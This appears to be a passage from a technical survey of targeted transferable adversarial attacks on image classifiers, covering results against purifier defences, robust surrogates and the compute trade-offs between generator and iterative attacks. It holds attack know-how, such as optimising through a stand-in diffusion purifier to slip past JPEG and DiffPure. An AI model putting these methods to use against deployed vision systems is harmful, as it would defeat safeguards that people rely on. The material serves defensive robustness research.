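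HGD stops weak attacks. In the same benchmark, the basic untargeted attack fooled VGG16 on 36.5% of images but HGD on only 5.9%. But against the targeted attacks, HGD performs much like an undefended network. Feature mixup scored the same against HGD as against VGG16, and the logit attack did better against HGD than against any of the seven undefended networks, where its best result was 24.7%.

One possible reason is that HGD learned to remove the kind of noise in its training examples, and a perturbation full of target-class features looks different. Another is that attacks transfer easily from ResNet50 to the classifier behind the denoiser. The benchmark doesn't include that classifier without its denoiser, so it can't separate the two explanations. Either way, an average across defenses that includes HGD mostly measures success against HGD. L2T's results against the five defenses average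 18.5%, but only 1.5% without HGD.

### The outlying OPS results

OPS, one of the untargeted methods in the benchmark, scored 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, 36.3% on randomised smoothing, 48.8% on NRP, 39.1% on DiffPure and 70.0% on HGD. No other iterative attack in the targeted tests got above 0.3% on the adversarially trained model.

The figures in the OPS row look much more like error rates than targeted success rates. If they were targeted success rates, OPS would do better against every defence than against any of the seven ordinary victims, where its best result was 34.3%. Under the basic untargeted attack, which barely transfers, the adversarially trained model already mislabelled 39.7% of pictures and the smoothed one 26.2%. A moderately strong attack would raise those rates to about the levels in the OPS row. The benchmark's only written formula for success also counts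 any wrong label, although the near-zero results of the other attacks show that their rows must use a stricter measure.

Wang and colleagues don't comment on the row, so a mix-up of measures is only an inference, but it is strong enough to justify leaving OPS out of any claim that a targeted attack has beaten these defences. SVRE, an attack that uses several surrogates, has a similar but smaller anomaly, with 18.1% against NRP but only 9.2% on ResNet50, which was apparently one of its own surrogates.

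### JPEG, blur and attackers who prepare for a purifier

The benchmark reports no results for JPEG compression or blur. The closest targeted results for iterative attacks come from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives the attacker the victim's own classifier, an ordinary ResNet50, and hides only the purifier in front of it. This is easier for the attacker than transfer to an unseen classifier, but it isolates the purifier's effect.

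Their plain attack optimises the picture on the classifier alone for 40 steps at ε = 16. The other two attacks prepare for a purifier by putting a stand-in between the picture and the classifier. The stand-in is a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. At every step, the attack works like this:

1. Pass the current picture through the stand-in purifier, which adds its own random noise.
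2. Pass the cleaned picture to the classifier and compute the loss for the target class.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, and average the losses.
4. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and the stand-in to the original pixels.

DiffPGD, an earlier method, uses one noisy pass per step. PGDTransfer, the version that Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose, uses five. The table gives targeted success rates in percent, with JPEG at quality 20% and a filter that replaces each value with the mean of a 5 × 5 window:

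| Attack | No purifier | JPEG | Mean filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 100.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| DiffPGD | 64.6 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 34.0 |
| PGDTransfer | 93.0 | 84.2 | 93.2 | 66.0 |

The plain attack, which has full access to the classifier's weights, always succeeds when there is no purifier but almost never succeeds through JPEG or a simple blur. PGDTransfer, which prepares for a purifier, succeeds 84.2% of the time through JPEG and 66.0% through DiffPure, although it doesn't optimise against either. Without a purifier, its success rate is only seven percentage points lower than the plain attack's.

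The stand-in has to be strong enough. In untargeted tests at ε = 4, attacks made with a stand-in based on the diffusion purifier got past DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with only 7.4% for attacks made with one based on the mean filter. A perturbation that survives a weak filter may depend on details that a diffusion model removes.

Given these results, the near-zero scores against NRP and DiffPure in the benchmark don't show that targeted perturbations can't survive a purifier, because none of the six attacks in the table above was built to pass through one. However, the attacker in the purifier tests had the victim's classifier, so an attacker without it should not expect to reach 66%. A generator could use the same method by training with a stand-in purifier in front of the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested only iterative attacks, so their results don't show whether generative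 or iterative attacks would gain more.

The logit attack should survive JPEG and blur better than the plain attack did, because it already optimises through random resizing and smooths its gradients. The benchmark's untargeted tests give some support for this. Adding gradient smoothing to the momentum attack raised its success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure and from 17.9% to 25.4% against HGD, while its success rate on VGG16 stayed at 57.9%. Smoothing spreads the perturbation into coarser patterns, which are the hardest for a purifier to separate from the image.

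Both generative and iterative attacks can produce coarse patterns. TTP smooths its generator's output, and *LFAA* (2023) trains a targeted generator that alters only an image's low frequencies, meaning its broad variations in brightness and colour. *Latent Transfer Attack*, an iterative method, optimises each image inside the compressed representation of an image generator, which also favours broad changes. Against purifiers, it reports gains of up to 34.3 points over earlier attacks, but only for untargeted attacks.

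### Robust surrogates against robust victims

All the attacks in the main comparisons started from ordinary surrogates. Adversarially trained victims look much less safe when the surrogate has had adversarial training too. Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures this way and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, with and without adversarial training, and ran an untargeted attack at ε = 16 on 2,000 pictures. The table gives the victims' average accuracy after the attack, so a lower figure means better transfer:

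| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims (%) | Ordinary victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Switching from ordinary to robust surrogates cut the accuracy of robust victims by 35 points, from 48.09% to 13.16%. This made them more vulnerable than ordinary victims, the reverse of the usual order. The effect held both within and across architectures. Robust victims' higher error rate on unaltered images can't explain the drop, because both accuracies are for the same victims.

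Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that a large perturbation budget can exaggerate the transfer of untargeted attacks, because a strong enough distortion may confuse many classifiers for unrelated reasons. They tested robust classifiers at ε = 4, using only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. A plain untargeted attack from an ordinary ResNet50 fooled a robust ResNet50 on 0.4% of images. The same kind of attack averaged 5.8% between robust models of different architectures. That rate is low, but these models are hard to fool even when attacked directly. An attack computed on the robust ViT-B itself succeeded on 42.0% of images, and one transferred to it from a robust Swin-B succeeded on 13.6%, about a third as often. At ε = 16, the average between robust models rose to 37.2%.

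To find out why, they marked each pixel value by whether raising it would noticeably increase the loss, noticeably decrease it, or do neither, and compared these maps between models. Maps from two ordinary classifiers, or from an ordinary and a robust one, had almost nothing in common. Maps from robust classifiers overlapped and concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture. Adversarial training seems to remove many of the weaknesses peculiar to one model, and those that remain are more often shared.

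This fits Zhao and colleagues' argument that targeted transfer depends on features that different models share, so robust surrogates may also help targeted attacks on robust victims. But these robust-to-robust results are all untargeted, and gains on untargeted attacks don't always carry over to targeted ones. In the 2026 benchmark, DRA, which fine-tunes its surrogate, reached 70.8% untargeted success on the adversarially trained model, compared with 40.6% for the momentum attack. SASD-WS, a targeted attack that retrains its surrogates by a different method, reached only 0.2% on the same model.

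Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer to the missing test in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. Their iterative attack, DRAP, uses three ordinary and two adversarially trained architectures as surrogates, and fine-tunes each into 40 slightly different versions. For each version, it finds the small extra change to the image that would most weaken the attack, then updates the image so that the attack still works after that change. They tested DRAP in untargeted and targeted settings, using ε = 16 for the latter, and included adversarially trained victims. They gave the rival attacks the same five architectures, so every attack had some adversarially trained surrogates.

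DRAP optimises each picture separately, and neither Awad and colleagues nor Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a targeted generator on a robust surrogate, so it is unknown whether TTP or M3D would gain as much. Naseer and colleagues found that training TTP on four ordinary ResNets instead of one raised its success on the radius-0.5 model from 4.63% to 14.23%, so generators can benefit from better surrogates against this defence. A useful experiment would be to train TTP on an adversarially trained ResNet50, run the logit attack on the same network, and test both on robust models of other architectures. At ε = 16, the robust surrogate might also raise both families' success rates far enough above zero to rank them.

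## Compute and data: when training a generator pays off

The success rates so far don't reflect how much compute each attack uses. TTP uses most of its compute in training, while the logit attack's total compute grows with every image, so which one uses less depends mainly on how many images the attacker wants misclassified as the same target class.

### Counting passes through the surrogate

Both methods send pictures through the surrogate and gradients back, so one picture going forward and backward (a "pass") is a convenient common unit. Naseer and colleagues trained each generator for 20 epochs, meaning 20 complete runs through the 50,000 source pictures, and every picture came with an augmented copy. Training for one target class therefore takes

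20 × 50,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 passes

The logit attack takes one pass per step, or 300 per picture. For n pictures, the two costs are equal when

300 · n = 2,000,000, so n ≈ 6,700

With fewer than about 6,700 pictures for a class, the logit attack needs fewer passes. With more, TTP does. The break-even point falls when the iterative attack does more work per picture:

| Iterative attack | Passes per picture | Break-even with TTP (pictures per class) |
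|---|---|---|
| Logit attack, 300 steps | 300 | 6,700 |
| S4ST, 900 steps | 900 | 2,200 |
| Everywhere, 200 steps with ten versions of the picture | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| S4ST, 900 steps with ten copies of the picture | 9,000 | 220 |

The extra passes can be worthwhile. In *S4ST*, a later paper on their attack, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared using one transformed copy per step with using ten. Using ten raised average success from 73.8% to 83.7% on seven transformers and from 92.3% to 95.8% on seven convolutional networks.

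By this count, Zeng and colleagues compared the everywhere attack with TTP at nearly equal compute, although they didn't set out to do so. They attacked 1,000 images for each of ten targets, the point at which the everywhere attack takes as many passes as TTP. With roughly equal passes, feature mixup combined with everywhere beat TTP by about 16 points.

FDA uses compute both for training and for each picture. Inkawhich and colleagues trained each small classifier on 512,000 examples, which need only forward passes through the surrogate, and then ran 10 steps per picture. If a forward pass takes half the compute of a forward and backward pass, and the five classifiers for a class share their forward passes, FDA uses less total compute than the logit attack beyond about 900 pictures per class. Without sharing, the threshold is about 4,400.

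An attacker could also train TTP for less time. After one epoch, or 100,000 passes, Naseer and colleagues' TTP generator already beat GAP and CDA generators trained for 20 epochs when attacking a VGG16 trained with stylised pictures. Training for only one epoch would lower the break-even point with the logit attack to about 330 pictures. But beating two older generators on one victim doesn't show that a one-epoch generator can match a converged iterative attack.

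### What the count leaves out

TTP's training also runs a batch of target-class pictures forward through the surrogate at every step, about a million pictures in all. Counting each as half a pass would raise the break-even point from 6,700 to about 8,300 pictures. An attacker could avoid nearly all of this computation by storing the surrogate's outputs after computing them once, because neither the 1,300 target pictures nor the surrogate changes during training.

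The generator's passes are a much bigger omission. Every training picture goes forward through the generator before it reaches the surrogate, and the gradient comes back through both networks. Measured times include this work, but they are only comparable on similar hardware. Zhao and colleagues needed about three seconds per picture for 300 steps on a Tesla P100, an older graphics processor. On a newer RTX 4090, Liu and colleagues' S4ST experiments took 1.44 seconds per picture for 900 steps with random resizing, or about 0.48 seconds for 300 steps, which is roughly six times faster.

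For TTP, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, report 13.1 hours of training per class, also on a 4090. Dividing 13.1 hours by the time per picture gives a second set of break-even points:

| Iterative attack | Steps | Seconds per picture | Break-even with TTP (pictures per class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 300 | 0.48 (scaled from 900 steps) | 98,000 |
| Random resizing | 900 | 1.44 | 33,000 |
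| S4ST | 900 | 1.45 | 33,000 |
| 3D rendering (ODI) | 900 | 5.11 | 9,200 |

For a 300-step attack, the break-even point measured in time is almost 15 times the 6,700 images estimated by counting passes. The generator probably accounts for much of the difference, since it has to produce a full-size image every time. Batch sizes and image-loading time may also contribute, because the timings come from two groups with different software. Sun and colleagues don't break the 13.1 hours down into epochs, so they may not have followed the original training schedule exactly. The figure is plausible, though, because Liu and colleagues report about 10 hours of training per class for M3D, a similar single-class generator.

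ODI and S4ST both use 900 passes per picture, but ODI takes 3.5 times as long because it renders the picture on a 3D object at every step. Counting passes can therefore also underestimate how long an iterative attack takes.

### One target class or a thousand

Training a generator is clearly the better choice if an attacker wants a million pictures classified as geese. The logit attack needs 300 million passes, while TTP needs 2 million for training and then one generator pass per picture. Based on measured times, the logit attack would take about 133 hours on a 4090. Training TTP would take 13.1 hours, and the million generator passes should add less than half that.

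With fewer images, which method is faster can depend on whether we count passes or hours. The larger version of the ten-target protocol uses 49,950 images per class. For one class, TTP needs about a seventh as many passes as the logit attack, but its measured time is 13.1 hours, compared with 6.7 for the logit attack.

Suppose the attacker has 1,000 pictures and wants a different wrong class for each. The logit attack still needs 300 passes per picture, or 300,000 in total, and takes about eight minutes. TTP needs 1,000 generators and 2 billion passes. Training the generators on one 4090, at 13.1 hours each, would take about a year and a half. Zeng and colleagues call this approach computationally prohibitive. Sun and colleagues found that training even 200 generators required too much computation, so they trained ten for each surrogate.

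For the ten classes that Naseer and colleagues covered, an attacker can skip training by downloading a public ResNet50 generator. The attacker then runs only forward passes, so TTP takes less compute than an iterative attack even for a single image.

An attacker can also reuse the perturbation from an iterative attack without training a network. Zhao and colleagues' grey-picture method needs only 300 passes per class, however many pictures the attacker alters. Zeng and colleagues added the everywhere scheme to this method and, in their own test on 100 classes, raised the success rate on ResNet50 from 20.7% to 25.1%. That is still far below the success rate of perturbations made for each picture.

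### Generators that serve many classes

A multi-class generator spreads its training cost over all the classes it covers. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes when 200 new ones arrive at a time. C-GSP, which they call HGN, and another multi-class method, ESMA, have to train again for each group. Their own generator, GAKer, takes a picture of the target class as input instead of a class label, so it can attempt classes that were not in its training. The last column divides each training time by the 0.48 seconds per picture of a 300-step attack:

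| Method | Training runs | Total hours | Break-even (pictures in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 1,000 | 13,100 | 98 million |
| ESMA | 5 | 680 | 5.1 million |
| C-GSP | 5 | 370 | 2.8 million |
| GAKer | 1 | 132 | 990,000 |

Whether these generators are worth training depends on the total number of pictures across the covered classes, not the number for each class. This helps an attacker with millions of pictures and many targets, but one with 1,000 pictures would still spend 132 hours training GAKer to avoid eight minutes of iterative attack.

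This saving can also lower the success rate. C-GSP trailed TTP by 12.5 points in the everywhere comparison. On the same ten classes, GAKer did better than TTP with ResNet50 as the surrogate, averaging 60.7% over seven victims against TTP's 52.9%, but worse with DenseNet121 (54.6% against 60.1%) and VGG19 (15.8% against 28.2%). GAKer's single training run lets it target all 1,000 classes, but its average from ResNet50 fell from 53.3% on the 200 classes used in training to 12.8% on the other 800.

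### Data as a separate cost

TTP requires source and target images that the logit attack doesn't need. There is no fixed rate for converting images into passes, because one attacker may have many processors but no images of a rare object, while another has the images but only one old processor.

How hard the pictures are to get matters more than their number. Source pictures are easy to get, since TTP works about as well with paintings. Target pictures can be harder. Naseer and colleagues took theirs from the ImageNet training set and discarded the labels, but someone had already sorted those pictures by class. Weng and colleagues showed that, with a different loss, an attacker can do without target pictures if the surrogate already recognises the class. More target pictures don't always help. Sun and colleagues got better results with 325 clear pictures per class than with 1,300, possibly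 because the larger set included blurred or partly hidden objects.

Extra data isn't unique to generators. The S4ST paper lists the pictures each method used in training next to its success rate. These averages are for the ten usual targets over five convolutional networks, five transformers and five models with robust training, with ResNet50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Family | Extra training pictures | Average success (%) |
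|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | Generative | 1.2 million | 30.9 |
| TTP | Generative | 50,000 | 39.1 |
| M3D | Generative | 50,000 | 63.8 |
| Feature mixup | Iterative | None | 71.5 |
| SASD-WS | Iterative | 1.2 million | 71.6 |
| S4ST | Iterative | None | 77.7 |

SASD-WS optimises each image separately, but first it retrains the surrogate on the whole ImageNet training set. On average it does no better than feature mixup, which needs only a small batch of other images during the attack. But SASD-WS beats S4ST on some victim models, including the one trained on stylised images (88.3% against 68.1%), so the average doesn't show that the training data was useless.

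Liu and colleagues object that methods trained on ImageNet use the same images the victim models were trained on, which breaks the rule that the attacker knows nothing about the victim. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies partly to S4ST, whose ResNet50 surrogate was trained on ImageNet. An attacker who downloads such a surrogate benefits from 1.2 million labelled images without collecting any.

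Tuning also takes compute. The automatic search for S4ST's settings took about two and a quarter hours on a 4090 GPU, roughly as long as attacking 5,600 images. But Liu and colleagues ran the search only once, whereas TTP has to train a new generator for each surrogate and target class.

### What counts as matched compute

Any rule that gives a generator and an iterative attack equal total compute can do so for only one number of images, and attackers differ in how many images they plan to attack.

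The simplest rule is to give every attack the same number of steps, as Wang and colleagues did for the iterative attacks in their benchmark. This suits a comparison of two attacks that differ only in their loss function. It is less fair to the logit attack in a comparison with the everywhere attack, which at its usual settings uses ten times as many passes per step. The rule also can't be applied to a trained generator, which takes no steps.

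Matching attacks by number of passes would account for the everywhere attack correctly and give the same result on any hardware, which makes it useful for comparing algorithms. But it leaves out the generator's computation and ODI's rendering. An attacker with a fixed set of pictures and a known list of targets should compare total time on the same machine, including any training still to be done. By that measure, the logit attack is better for 1,000 pictures per class, and TTP is better for a million.

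Some attackers have to alter pictures as they arrive, for example from a live camera. They can train for as long as they like beforehand, so only the delay per picture matters. Yang and colleagues point out that generators have the advantage when time is limited, and Zeng and colleagues concede the same about trained generators. The timings above understate this advantage. Liu and colleagues processed ten pictures at once, so an average of 1.44 seconds per picture means that each batch takes about 14 seconds.

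A defender who wants to know how badly a model could fail has little reason to limit either family of attacks. Zhao and colleagues argue that artificial limits on a real attacker's computing power make little sense. The defender should run iterative attacks until more steps and more copies per step stop helping, train generators until their success on unseen models levels off, and record the compute and data each uses.
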